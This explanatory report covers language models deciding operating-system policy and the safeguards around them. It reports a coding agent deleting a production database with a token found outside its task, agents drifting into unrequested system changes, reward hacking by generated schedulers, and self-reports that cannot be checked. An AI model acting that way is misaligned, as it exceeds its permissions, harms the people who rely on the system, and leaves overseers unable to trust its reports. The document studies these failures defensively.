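# Language models as decision engines of operating systems: safety, oversight and the checking of self-reported state

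## Operating systems, control loops and the place of a language model

An operating system is the software layer between a computer's hardware and the programs that run on it. It divides the processor, memory and storage among those programs and controls which files and devices each one may use. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand. Since 2023, researchers have proposed giving some of these decisions to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given passage. A few groups have built systems that tune the Linux operating system this way. The model then serves as the decision engine, the component that chooses what the system does next.

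A hand-written rule produces only a decision, while a language model also produces statements about its confidence, its actions and their results. Some of these statements are false, and other software can act on them, which creates a risk separate from that of a bad decision.

### What an operating system decides

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Operating Systems* describes the operating system as a resource manager for the processor, memory and disk. A computer usually runs many more programs than it has processors, so the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, gives each program a short turn. It switches between them quickly enough that each appears to have its own processor. When memory runs short, the kernel moves data that no program has used for a while to a reserved part of the disk called the swap area, which is much slower to read than memory. The kernel also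 keeps files on the disk, with an index of where each one is stored. It controls access to all of these resources through permissions, for example by checking whether a program may open a file before opening it.

None of these jobs has a single right answer. The same chapter names efficiency and fairness among many possible goals, and the two can easily conflict. A server that gives all its spare memory to its busiest program may get the most work done per hour while a less busy program runs very slowly.

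Designers therefore separate policy, the way a choice is made, from mechanism, the machinery that carries it out. Dewan (2004), in *Policy and Mechanism in an Operating System*, gives "first come, first served" as an example of a policy and a queue of requests as the mechanism that implements it. For the processor, Kutztown University's *Virtual CPU (Scheduling)* classifies switching from one program to another as mechanism and choosing the next program as policy.

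Separating policy from mechanism lets people replace a policy without changing the mechanism. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (Levin et al., 1975) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel consisted almost entirely of mechanisms, while programs outside the kernel supplied the policies. The kernel kept only the policy it needed to arbitrate fairly between conflicting requests for the physical machine. This arrangement is worth copying when a language model supplies the outside policy, because the kernel can still guarantee every program a minimum share of the machine, however poor the model's policy is.

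Most policies in use are fixed rules. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Operating Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 88 papers, notes that operating systems often rely on hard-coded heuristics that adapt poorly when usage changes, and reviews attempts to improve on them with machine learning. One research group put a small neural network into the Linux kernel to imitate the rule that spreads programs across processors. Another built LinnOS, in which a small network predicts how a solid-state drive will perform on each request. Even for networks this small, Zhang and colleagues consider the overhead of running them a critical limit, because the kernel cannot wait long for an answer.

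A large language model often takes seconds to answer, so it cannot choose which program runs next, a decision a kernel may make thousands of times a second. It can, however, revise the rules the kernel uses to choose. The slower part of a system that sets policy is called the control plane, and it is the most plausible place for a language model, though a model may not be worth using even there. *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?* (Pochelu, Cartiaux and Schleich, 2026) reviews 74 papers on AI for supercomputers. It mentions operating systems built around language models as an opportunity, but notes that heuristics and rule-based algorithms often remain easier to deploy and maintain.

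### The control loop

A policy can only improve if something measures its effects. In a control loop, engineers measure the system, decide, act, and measure again, usually by automatic means. A thermostat is a household example. Kephart and Chess, two researchers at IBM, argued in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003) for computer systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. A diagram in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) shows the loop as four stages (monitor, analyze, plan and execute) around a shared store of knowledge. The loop's measurements are called telemetry. They come from counters and probes, and a model in the loop does not write them. The actuator is the part that turns a decision into a change, for instance by writing a setting or running a command.

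In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a server has 64 gigabytes of memory and runs three services. The database has a limit of 32 gigabytes, a cache of popular web pages has 20, and a job that compiles the day's sales report at night has 8. The remaining 4 belong to the operating system. Once a minute, a small control program reads telemetry on how much memory each service uses, how long it waits for data from the swap area, and how fast it answers. The program passes these numbers to a language model together with the operator's goals, such as having the database answer within 50 milliseconds and the report ready by six in the morning. One night, the reporting job spends most of its time waiting for the swap area. The model proposes cutting the cache's limit to 14 gigabytes and raising the reporting job's limit to 14. The control program writes the new limits, the kernel enforces them, and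 a minute later the control program reads the telemetry again.

The model sets policy here and the kernel supplies the mechanism. The last reading closes the loop by showing whether the new limits helped. The report may be slow for some reason unrelated to memory, or the database may have relied on the cache more than anyone knew and now has to answer requests that the cache used to serve. Checking that the new limits were written correctly would not reveal either problem.

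### Two meanings of "LLM operating system"

The term "LLM operating system" (LLM for large language model) covers two nearly opposite arrangements. In one, as in this server, the model makes the system's decisions. In the other, the model is a scarce resource like the processor, and an ordinary scheduler shares it among the programs that need it.

*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting the model in charge. It likens the model to the kernel, its context window (the stretch of text it can take in at once) to memory, external data stores to files, and the user's prompts to commands. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling software tools, take the place of applications. The paper also suggests that the model might schedule users' requests when these exceed what the tools can handle. A later overview, *Model-Native Computing Architecture*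 (2026), credits it with the earliest systematic version of the analogy. The 2023 paper offers only the analogy and a research roadmap, and gives no evidence on whether a model would make a good kernel.

*Herding LLaMaS* (Kamath and Yadalam, 2024) proposes using a language model to help an operating system adapt to new kinds of memory and processor, each of which otherwise requires another round of tuning by developers. An administrator describes the new device in plain text. The language model reads this description along with the program that is about to run, and encodes the features that should influence decisions. A smaller prediction model uses this guidance to make decisions while the program runs. The paper gives the example of an imaginary memory that is fast only for frequently used data. The language model's guidance is to put such data there. When hardware counters later show heavy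 use of data in ordinary memory, the smaller model moves that data to the new memory.

The evidence was three prompts to ChatGPT. In the first, ChatGPT correctly sorted the variables of a matrix program between the main processor's memory and the graphics processor's. However, the variables carried the prefixes h_ and d_, which graphics programmers commonly use for "host" and "device", so ChatGPT could have worked out the answer from the names alone. In the second, it chose frequently used arrays for the imaginary memory. In the third, it assigned a matrix multiplication to the graphics processor and pointer-heavy code to the main one. Kamath and Yadalam did not measure whether any machine ran faster. Their division of labour is more interesting than the test. The language model interprets the device before the run, the loop then depends on counters, and nothing relies at any point on the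 model's account of its own work.

The subtitle of the 2023 paper already used the name AIOS. Ge and three of the co-authors then helped build a system under that name, but reversed its meaning. Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AIOS*, which addresses two practical problems that arise when several agents share one model. An agent that sends many requests can crowd out the others, and requests that overfill the graphics card's memory fail and have to start again. AIOS splits each agent's query into calls, such as "generate text" or "run a tool", and places them in central queues. It serves the calls by one of two classic rules: first in, first out, which takes them in order of arrival, or round robin, which gives each a slice of time in turn. Because a model can take a long time to produce one answer, AIOS can also interrupt it, save the unfinished output and resume later.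 Mei and colleagues report that agents ran up to 2.1 times as fast.

The model in AIOS is a "core", like a processor core, and does not decide the order in which requests run. A normal operating system underneath still manages the hardware. A false statement from the model can mislead the agent that requested it, but it cannot change the order of the queue. On the memory server, a false statement might change how much memory the database gets. This report is about the second case, in which the model makes the decisions.

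These papers are now dated, but both lines of work have continued. On the sharing side, *AgentRM* (She, 2026) schedules agents with a multi-level feedback queue, a decades-old design that sorts jobs into queues of different priority according to how they behave. *Quine* (2026) describes agents that run as ordinary operating-system processes, so that the existing kernel can schedule them. AIOS moved towards agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. *LiteCUA* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) runs such an agent inside a virtual machine because some of its operations are irreversible.

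*AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two arrangements. Its "Agent Kernel" takes requests in everyday language, breaks them into steps and sends the steps to a conventional operating system, which still manages the files, the network and the hardware drivers. It also rations use of the language models, for example by limiting how much text each agent may send through them. The paper presents a vision and reports no experiments. Liu and colleagues warn that, given a vague command such as "clean up my workspace", such a system could permanently delete project files. They call for strict isolation and for snapshots from which the system can be restored.

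Other proposals start from distrust of the model. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) first assumes that language models may be wrong and may be under an attacker's influence. It therefore requires enforcement, audit and safety decisions to be deterministic, and the model's reasoning to be separable from its execution. This is close to Hydra's separation of policy from mechanism, but Hydra's designers wanted flexibility, whereas here the mechanism protects the machine from whatever sets the policy. A second proposal with almost the same title, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), argues that the term "agent operating system" now covers such different designs that it needs a reference architecture.

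In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the coding agents on developers' machines already function as operating systems. Such an agent shares the machine's resources among several tasks, mediates between those tasks and the outside world, and keeps state from one session to the next. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents. Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 were missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as limits on resource use or an audit trail that the audited program cannot alter. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, and the title means that whatever the model outputs runs, by default, with the user's full authority. The models became decision engines for a whole machine gradually, through successive product features, without anyone having planned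 it.

### Three kinds of self-report

A self-report is any statement by a model about its internal state, its actions or their results. A decision such as "Set the cache to 14 gigabytes" is not a self-report. It may be unwise but cannot be false, although the sentences around it can be.

When a language model says "I am 90% sure", it is reporting its own internal state. Suppose the model on the memory server says it is 90% sure that the cache can spare 6 gigabytes. An operator can eventually tell from the counters whether the cache could spare them, but not whether the model was 90% sure. From outside, the operator can only collect many such statements and check whether about nine in ten are correct.

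When a model says "I read every file", it is reporting its own actions. Suppose the operator has told the model to read the configuration files of all three services before it changes any limit. The new limits may look sensible whether or not the model read the files, so they can't be used to check the report. A record of which files the model opened could be used, as long as something other than the model keeps it. The agents that Li and colleagues studied write their own audit logs.

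A model might start a replica, a second copy of a database on another machine, to take over most of the requests so that the local database needs only 8 gigabytes instead of 32. "The replica has arrived" is a report about the result of that action. Its truth depends on external state, the facts about a machine or service that anyone can read without relying on the model. If the connection breaks halfway through the copy, a report that the model issued the copy command is still true, but a report that the replica has arrived is false.

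On the memory server, self-reports could enter the loop at every stage. In measurement, the designer may let the model condense the services' logs, with only the model's own statement as evidence that it went through all of them. In the decision, the control program may apply changes without asking a human whenever the model reports at least 90% confidence. After the action, the control program may accept the model's report that a command worked. Li and colleagues describe a small version of this in coding agents, where a task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the running process, so the process can keep running after the task is reported as stopped. If the reporting job "stopped" in this way, its 14 gigabytes would remain unavailable to other jobs.

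The second measurement carries the most risk. If the control program accepts the statement "the replica has arrived" instead of querying the other machine, it immediately cuts the local database to 8 gigabytes. If the copy failed, the only working database must then handle the same load with a quarter of its former memory. A minute later, the telemetry will show slow responses but not their cause. If the model's notes from each round are part of its input for the next, the model will treat the missing replica as present when it looks for the cause.

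## How a model's decision reaches the kernel

On the memory server, the model has a minute to decide, because the kernel goes on enforcing the old limits until the control program writes new ones. Processor time is harder to share out this way. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) puts the interval between scheduling events at 1 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In its tests, a small language model on a data-centre graphics card took a median of 13.5 milliseconds to answer with a single digit, which is long enough for 1,350 to 13,500 scheduling events.

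More capable models are slower still. TuxBot, which tunes Linux while applications are running, uses two of Google's Gemini models. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports 1 to 2.6 seconds per decision for the quicker model and 8 to 16 seconds for the one that reasons at length.

The model can therefore only set policy, and researchers have built three ways for it to do so. It can set numeric parameters in the existing scheduler, write a new scheduler, or pick one from a list that people have prepared. These methods differ mainly in how much damage a wrong answer can do.

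### Setting numbers

Linux has long let administrators adjust its scheduler through numeric settings called knobs. One of them, min_granularity_ns, sets the shortest turn a program gets on the processor. Shorter turns let a waiting program run sooner, but the machine then wastes more time switching between programs. *Speculative Actions* (2025) describes an experiment in which two models, one fast and one slow, tune this knob. Its default in the version of Linux used for the experiment was 3 milliseconds, and the models were prompted to explore values from 0.05 to 50 milliseconds.

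LumOS, from Columbia University, has a language model adjust such knobs continuously. According to the project page of Columbia's DAPLab, it reads counters that Linux already keeps, so it requires no changes to the applications or the kernel. The model receives these measurements with a summary of recent trends and proposes new values for knobs such as min_granularity_ns and latency_ns. The latter is the period within which the scheduler tries to give every waiting program a turn.

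In *An Expert in Residence* (2025), Liargkovas, Jabrayilov and colleagues compared the model with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that builds a statistical estimate of how settings affect performance and uses it to pick the next setting to try. The model did 5% better when tuning one setting and 7.1% better when tuning two. It also beat a human expert by 2.98% overall, a small enough margin that a different expert might have matched it. When the application's response times were unavailable, the model could work from substitutes, such as the number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle, without making the slowest responses worse.

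The same paper proposes making each change as a transaction. The system would apply the new values provisionally, then either commit them or revert to the old ones, and some changes could require human approval first. DAPLab adds checks on units, ranges and consistency between values. These safeguards are sensible, but the published gains are in speed and don't show how often the safeguards would catch a bad setting. A kernel setting is much easier to restore than a deleted file, but reverting restores only the value. If a bad setting has let thousands of requests pile up, the service may stay slow after the old value is back.

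TuxBot extends the idea to as many as 41 knobs, covering processor power, memory, disks and networking as well as scheduling. The model fills in a structured reply and never writes to the kernel itself. An ordinary program accepts only knobs on the current list with permitted values, then writes those values to the kernel. If a write fails, the previous configuration stays in place. Liargkovas and colleagues restricted the model this way because, in a database test, an agent with terminal access drifted into switching off processor cores and changing how the disks order their requests.

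A program that checks each value separately cannot detect when permitted values make a bad combination. The clearest example involves MLOS, a conventional optimizer that Liargkovas and colleagues used to tune eight knobs for Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. Ten seconds into the run, the 99th-percentile latency, the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, was 1.43 milliseconds. Ten seconds later, MLOS had set the processor to spend long periods polling the network for new data and had also restricted how deeply it could sleep. Each value was within its range, but the latency had risen to 64.18 milliseconds.

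Later in the same run, MLOS set the processor's minimum speed to 70% and its maximum to 10%. Latency rose to 15 milliseconds, but the number of requests served per second hardly changed, so an operator watching only that number would have missed the slowdown. A single hand-written rule could forbid a minimum above the maximum. A rule against the earlier combination would be harder to write, because that combination was bad for this workload but might suit another.

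A language model can make the same kind of mistake, though in these tests it did so less often. TuxBot performed worse than the default settings in 16.9% of its five-second measurement windows, compared with 28.8% for MLOS, excluding the two workloads on which the conventional tuners did worst. An operator who turns on such a tuner can expect it to slow the service about one-sixth of the time while it searches.

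### Writing a scheduler

Since version 6.12, Linux can also replace its scheduling policy instead of only adjusting it with knobs. A facility called sched_ext lets it load a new scheduler while the machine is running. The scheduler consists of eBPF programs, small pieces of code that the kernel loads on request and runs inside itself. A fault in this code could crash the machine, so a part of the kernel called the eBPF verifier checks the programs before they run and rejects any that might access forbidden memory or never finish.

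According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, a loaded scheduler can take over all ordinary tasks and group the processors in any way. The kernel restores the default scheduler if it detects an error, if a runnable task stalls, or if an administrator presses a special key combination.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, first tested whether a model could write a scheduler without help. They gave the coding agent Claude Code an empty folder and full permissions, and asked for a scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival, which is about the simplest kind. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes, 221 calls to the model and about $6 for a job that they estimate takes an expert five minutes. Of the other two, one ended in pseudo-code and one produced a tool for observing a scheduler. The working version was slower than Linux's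 default scheduler on some workloads. The agent also needed administrator rights throughout and could have crashed the machine while testing its code.

Their system, SchedCP, takes those rights away and puts a series of checks between the agent and the kernel. The eBPF verifier comes first. It does not check scheduling logic, so SchedCP then applies its own static analysis, which inspects the code without running it, to look for faults such as unfairness. Next, SchedCP compiles the code and tests it for correctness and speed in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine in which a crash does no harm. A scheduler that passes receives a signed deployment token that permits a canary deployment, a limited trial under monitoring. If performance drops during the trial, a circuit breaker automatically restores the last scheduler known to work.

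The order makes sense because each check catches faults that the previous one cannot detect. However, the evaluation covers speed and cost, not how many faulty schedulers each stage stopped, so it does not show how well the checks work. The two middle stages can also miss unfair scheduling, because it often depends on which tasks are running together, and a test in a virtual machine can only cover the mixtures of tasks that someone thought to include.

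SchedCP's best-known result is a 1.79-times speedup in compiling the Linux kernel. Compilation took 13.57 seconds with the default scheduler and 8.31 seconds with scx_rusty, the agent's first choice. After three rounds of feedback, the agent switched to scx_layered, which brought the total speedup to 1.79 times. Both schedulers were written by people and came from the same public collection. The paper's conclusion credits the speedup to generated policies, but the experiment measured the effect of selecting and configuring existing schedulers.

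SchedCP's agent needed feedback from repeated measurements to beat the default scheduler on schbench, a test of how quickly a scheduler wakes waiting tasks. The agent's first choice was worse than the default, raising 99th-percentile latency from 40.3 to 46.1 milliseconds and cutting throughput by 19%. Three rounds later, it had settled on scx_rusty, which brought the latency down to 19.1 milliseconds.

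Zheng and colleagues also tested newly written code on eight batch jobs, each with 39 short tasks and one much longer task. The agent identified this pattern and wrote a scheduler that starts the longest task first, which cut the total time by 20% on average. An engineer who knew the pattern could have written the rule at once. The model's contribution was recognizing the pattern in unfamiliar programs. Claude Opus did so for all eight jobs, while the smaller Claude Sonnet could not.

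*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes a complete new scheduler every time. It first measures the target application under Linux's default scheduler. A model then drafts a structured plan stating which tasks should get priority and under what conditions. MorphSched uses the plan to define the interface between the part of the scheduler that runs in the kernel and the part that controls it from outside. Two separate model threads write the two parts to fit that interface. MorphSched compiles the result, submits it to the eBPF verifier, loads it and runs the application again. The model repairs the code if it fails, and changes the plan if the code works but the application is no faster.

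Zhang and colleagues tried 120 combinations of machine, application and competing background work. The generated schedulers improved the main measure in every combination, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. MorphSched built each scheduler for one combination and tested it on that same combination. The results therefore show how well MorphSched can fit a scheduler to a known load, but not how that scheduler performs when the load changes.

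MorphSched had mixed results against hand-written schedulers. With processor-heavy background work, it cut the 99th-percentile latency of Redis, a widely used data store, from 10.06 to 6.40 milliseconds, but two hand-written schedulers had lower latency. On a calculation benchmark competing with a kernel build, MorphSched raised throughput from 3,357 to 3,706, while the hand-written schedulers reached 1,802 to 2,218.

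In selected runs totalling 69 rounds, 12 candidates failed to compile or were rejected by the eBPF verifier. Of the 57 that passed these checks, MorphSched accepted 24 and rejected the other 33, more than half, because they missed the performance target.

### Safe code that starves a process

A scheduler can miss a performance target or, more seriously, starve a process, which means the process is ready to run but never gets the processor. The eBPF verifier does not prevent this, because a scheduler can starve a process without accessing forbidden memory or looping endlessly.

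A kernel patch by Vernet (2022), in *sched_ext*, contains a working example. Whenever a task becomes ready, the kernel calls a function in the loaded scheduler that is supposed to queue the task. The patch gives a sample scheduler an option to skip tasks at a regular interval, such as every tenth one, by returning without queueing them. The code is memory-safe and finishes almost immediately, but the skipped task waits. In the patch's sample log, the skipped task is the program that passes messages between other programs on a Linux machine, and it had been waiting for 6.478 seconds.

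Vernet wrote this option to test the watchdog that the patch adds. The watchdog guards against a scheduler failing to run ready tasks for too long, which he calls the "most common and critical" way for such a scheduler to misbehave. The kernel records when each task becomes ready and removes the scheduler if it finds that any task has waited longer than a time limit. The limit is 30 seconds unless the scheduler sets a shorter one, and the kernel scans the waiting tasks at intervals of half the limit.

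The watchdog prevents a permanent freeze but still allows long, harmful delays. With the default limit and a scan every 15 seconds, a starved task may wait up to 45 seconds before the kernel steps in. The clock also restarts whenever the task runs, so a scheduler that gave the database on the memory server a few milliseconds every 29 seconds would never trigger the watchdog, even though the operator wants answers within 50 milliseconds. The same treatment might be acceptable for the nightly sales report for an hour or two. The kernel has no information about which of the two matters more.

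A model that tries to improve a single number may well produce a scheduler of this kind. Zhang and colleagues warn of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. The easiest way to make Redis respond faster is to stop everything else. MorphSched therefore also measures the background work and calculates a shortfall:

V = max(0, (ρ × T₀ − T) / T₀)

Here T₀ is the background throughput under Linux's default scheduler, T is the throughput under the new one, and ρ is the share of T₀ that the new scheduler must preserve. MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if V is zero and the main application has met its target, so a gain for the main application can't make up for a background shortfall.

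In one case, Redis competed with a background program that completed 40,743 operations per second under the default scheduler. With ρ at 0.85, a value from one of MorphSched's plans for Redis, the floor would be about 34,600 operations per second. The generated scheduler kept 89.2% of the background throughput, about 36,300 operations per second, so V was zero. It also cut Redis's 99th-percentile latency from 14.087 to 10.879 milliseconds. If the scheduler had halved the background throughput, V would have been 0.35 and MorphSched would have rejected the scheduler, no matter how fast Redis became.

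This protects only the work that someone measures. In that case the generated scheduler recognized Redis and its competitor by name and put all other tasks in a shared queue that is meant to prevent starvation. The formula does not test whether it does. On the memory server, a floor for the reporting job would not protect the cache. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not formally prove correctness, and they call for stronger analysis and longer stress tests before anyone uses such schedulers in production.

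### Choosing from a prepared list

AKTS restricts the action space, the set of things the model can cause to happen, much more tightly. People write a small library of scheduling policies in advance. Before the scheduler goes into service, the eBPF verifier checks each policy, and AKTS installs them in numbered slots inside the kernel. The model is designed to read telemetry about ten times a second and output only an integer, the number of a slot. At every scheduling event, a short program called the dispatcher reads that integer and jumps to the policy in the corresponding slot.

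Changing the policy then takes a single write to memory. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh measured a median time of 920 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), about the same as changing an ordinary scheduler setting. Writing new code means compiling and checking it again, which takes seconds to minutes. In AKTS the model never submits code, so the eBPF verifier has nothing to reject while the system is running.

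The models they tried needed this protection. They asked the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a very small language model, to choose between policies 0 and 1. Of its 48 answers, 16 were invalid, usually "3" and once "0.3". To see what an invalid number would do, they pointed the dispatcher at an empty slot while the scheduler was running. All 60,217 invocations fell back to Linux's standard way of assigning a processor. Every program in the test finished, and the kernel logged no errors.

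This result applies only after an integer has reached the kernel. Another program first has to convert the model's text into that integer, and a poorly written one could truncate "0.3" to 0, which is a valid slot. The system should reject such an answer before converting it.

Better prompting removed the invalid answers but exposed a worse problem. The versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters each gave the same number whether the load was high or low, and each was right in 20 of 40 cases, the average expected from a coin toss. Forcing the output to be either 0 or 1 made no difference, and a format check would have passed every answer.

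Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh's main performance test shows how much a valid but wrong choice can slow a service down. They ran a service that answers requests with a language model on four processor cores shared with eight programs doing background calculations. Requests came in steadily, then in a burst, then steadily again. One policy favoured the requests and the other favoured the background work. During the burst, the service produced the first piece of an answer after a median of 225.8 milliseconds and served 1,132 requests under the first policy, compared with 358 milliseconds and 738 requests under the second. If a model always picked the second policy, the service would serve about a third fewer requests in every burst without causing an error.

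Switching between the two policies at the right moments gave nearly the best results of both policies. The median wait was 229 milliseconds, and the background programs completed 97% as much work as they did under the policy that favoured them. However, an oracle that already knew the right policy for each phase did the switching in place of a language model. The test shows that the actuator works and that good switching would improve performance, but not that a model can do the switching.

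Models much larger than 3 billion parameters might easily distinguish high load from low, but they would also take longer, as TuxBot's timings suggest. If a model needed ten seconds to decide, its decision would come after an eight-second burst like those in this test had ended.

The table compares the three designs, using the figures from these tests where there are any.

| Design | What the model can express | Delay | Worst outcome of a wrong answer | Remaining risk |
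|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting numbers (LumOS, TuxBot) | Values for existing settings | 1 to 16 seconds to decide in TuxBot, about a microsecond to write | A permitted combination slows a service badly, and the backlog can outlast the setting | Checks on single values miss how settings interact |
| Writing code (SchedCP, MorphSched) | Almost any scheduling policy | Minutes per attempt in SchedCP | The new scheduler starves a process until the watchdog or an operator removes it | Tests cover only the loads and processes that someone measures |
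| Choosing a policy (AKTS) | One of a few prepared policies | 13.5 milliseconds to decide with a very small model, under a microsecond to switch | An unsuitable policy stays in force for as long as the model keeps choosing it | A wrong valid number looks the same as a right one, and a policy in the library may itself be unfair |

One advantage of the prepared list, which the table does not show, is that people can test every policy on it against every load they expect before the model makes its first choice. They cannot do this for 41 knobs, which would have about 2.2 trillion combinations even if each knob had only two positions. If the operator can name a few situations that call for different policies, the list looks like the better choice, and little flexibility is lost. The list will not help with a workload that nobody foresaw, which is where writing new code is most useful.

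### Whether a simpler controller would do

This machinery is worthwhile only if the language model makes better decisions than a more predictable method that needs less computation. For AKTS, nobody has shown this yet. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh say that a model must still outperform a bandit, a simple algorithm that tries the available options and gradually favours those that work best. An even simpler rule might be enough for their test. The number of simultaneous requests jumped from 2 to 32 when the burst began, so a program that switched policy at 10 requests would have detected the burst.

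SchedCP's comparison is also weak. Zheng and colleagues compared their agent with reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from rewards by trial and error, but they did not retrain those methods for the new machine, and the methods brought no improvement. A stronger baseline would have been a script that tries every available scheduler and keeps the fastest. Zhang and colleagues counted 14 schedulers in the public collection that SchedCP's agent chose from. Running a 14-second kernel build once under each would take a little over three minutes. The script would not adjust each scheduler's settings, as the agent can, but comparing the two would show how much of the 1.79× speedup comes from the model.

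The best evidence comes from TuxBot. Liargkovas and colleagues tested it on 13 workloads against four other methods, all tuning the same knobs: MLOS, a simpler Bayesian optimizer, and two reinforcement-learning methods. After tuning, performance with TuxBot was on average 72.5% better than with Linux's default settings. The other four methods all did worse than the defaults, MLOS by 31.9%. The paper's headline claim that TuxBot outperforms the strongest alternative by 153.3% comes from these figures.

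Much of that number comes from two workloads, Memcached and the search engine Xapian, on which the conventional tuners let a queue build up and never recovered. Without these two, TuxBot was 87.2% better than the defaults and MLOS 50.5% better, which makes TuxBot's lead over MLOS about 24%. Avoiding such failures is an advantage on a live machine, and an operator might value it more than the 24%. But a conventional tuner that restored the defaults whenever latency rose sharply might have avoided some of them too.

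The final phase of the test also favoured TuxBot, because it stopped changing settings after 30 rounds while MLOS went on experimenting. An operator using MLOS would probably also stop then and keep the best settings found so far. The first 30 rounds give a fairer comparison, because both systems were still searching. In those rounds, TuxBot still performed about 28% better than MLOS on the same 11 workloads, improving on the defaults by 73.2% compared with 35.6% for MLOS.

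The gap between TuxBot and MLOS depends on the number of knobs. With one or two, both stayed close to the defaults and differed little. The gap appeared at four to eight knobs and became large from 16. This fits the explanation from Liargkovas and colleagues that a conventional optimizer has no information about what each knob does, whereas a language model has been trained on text about the knobs and can leave out combinations that make no sense. This knowledge saves little searching with two knobs but a great deal with 41.

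The comparison does not include a controller with rules written by an engineer, which most operators would consider first. Liargkovas and colleagues argue that nobody could write all the rules by hand, because too many knobs interact in ways that depend on the hardware and the workload. That is plausible for all 41 knobs, but less convincing for an operator who cares about only one database and five or six settings.

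In a test run by the system's developers, a language model beat several automatic optimizers by a useful margin at tuning many settings at once. These experiments have not yet shown that a model beats good hand-written rules, or that it can choose reliably from a short list while the load is changing.

One variant of TuxBot uses the model only for the first ten rounds, less than a minute of measurements, to narrow the range of each knob. MLOS then searches within the narrower ranges. Over all the workloads, this did worse than keeping the model in the loop. In the test with all 41 knobs, which covered three workloads, it performed less well during the search but ended 203.9% above the defaults, against 155.9% for the full system. An operator who can accept worse performance during the search could stop using the model after those ten rounds, and from then on no decision would depend on anything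 the model reported.

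## Broad permissions, destructive actions and undo

TuxBot's model can only propose values for settings on a list, and the model in AKTS can only name a slot. Many administrative jobs need a wider range of actions. An agent that repairs a broken service may have to read logs, edit files, restart programs and create storage. Operators therefore often give it a shell, which runs typed commands, or a credential for a cloud provider's API, which lets software send requests to the provider. Nobody can test every command such an agent might send. The kernel offers little protection, because it handles a deletion like any other request if the program has the right permissions.

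### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

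According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that the provider accepts as proof of authority. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

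The agent later said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. It sent Railway one request, volumeDelete, with the volume's ID. The API required no confirmation, and the production database was gone within nine seconds. Its backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. The latest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The wrong assumption could do this much damage only because the token covered production and the backups were stored with the data.

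Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the production volume immediately. The other details come from Crane: what the agent was working on, why it turned to deletion, how long this took and which rules were in its instructions. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) report also attributes these details to him.

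The two accounts differ on token permissions and backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

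Railway had recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Until then, PocketOS ran on the three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

Railway's web dashboard already had soft deletion, which hides data immediately but keeps it for 48 hours so that the customer can undo the deletion. The older API route that the agent used skipped this delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and now also delays the deletion of backups.

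### An explanation written afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. It wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls the reply a confession and presents it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

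The model wrote its reply after the deletion, in answer to a question from the person it had harmed, and could have composed a plausible apology from the conversation alone. The reply is therefore not a record like a log, which software writes as each action happens. A log of the agent's requests would show whether it had opened the documentation, so that part of the reply can be checked. But no log of requests can confirm the statement "I guessed", because it describes the model's internal state at an earlier moment.

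ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, who finds the agent's explanation revealing and accepts it as true. He is right that access control failed, but Railway's description of the token is enough to show this without the agent's explanation.

A model's explanation is much more useful when it points to a log. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude read the user's log and found an rm -rf command, which deletes whole directories without asking for confirmation. The command listed three project folders and then "~/", the user's home directory. The user could check the diagnosis by reading the same line.

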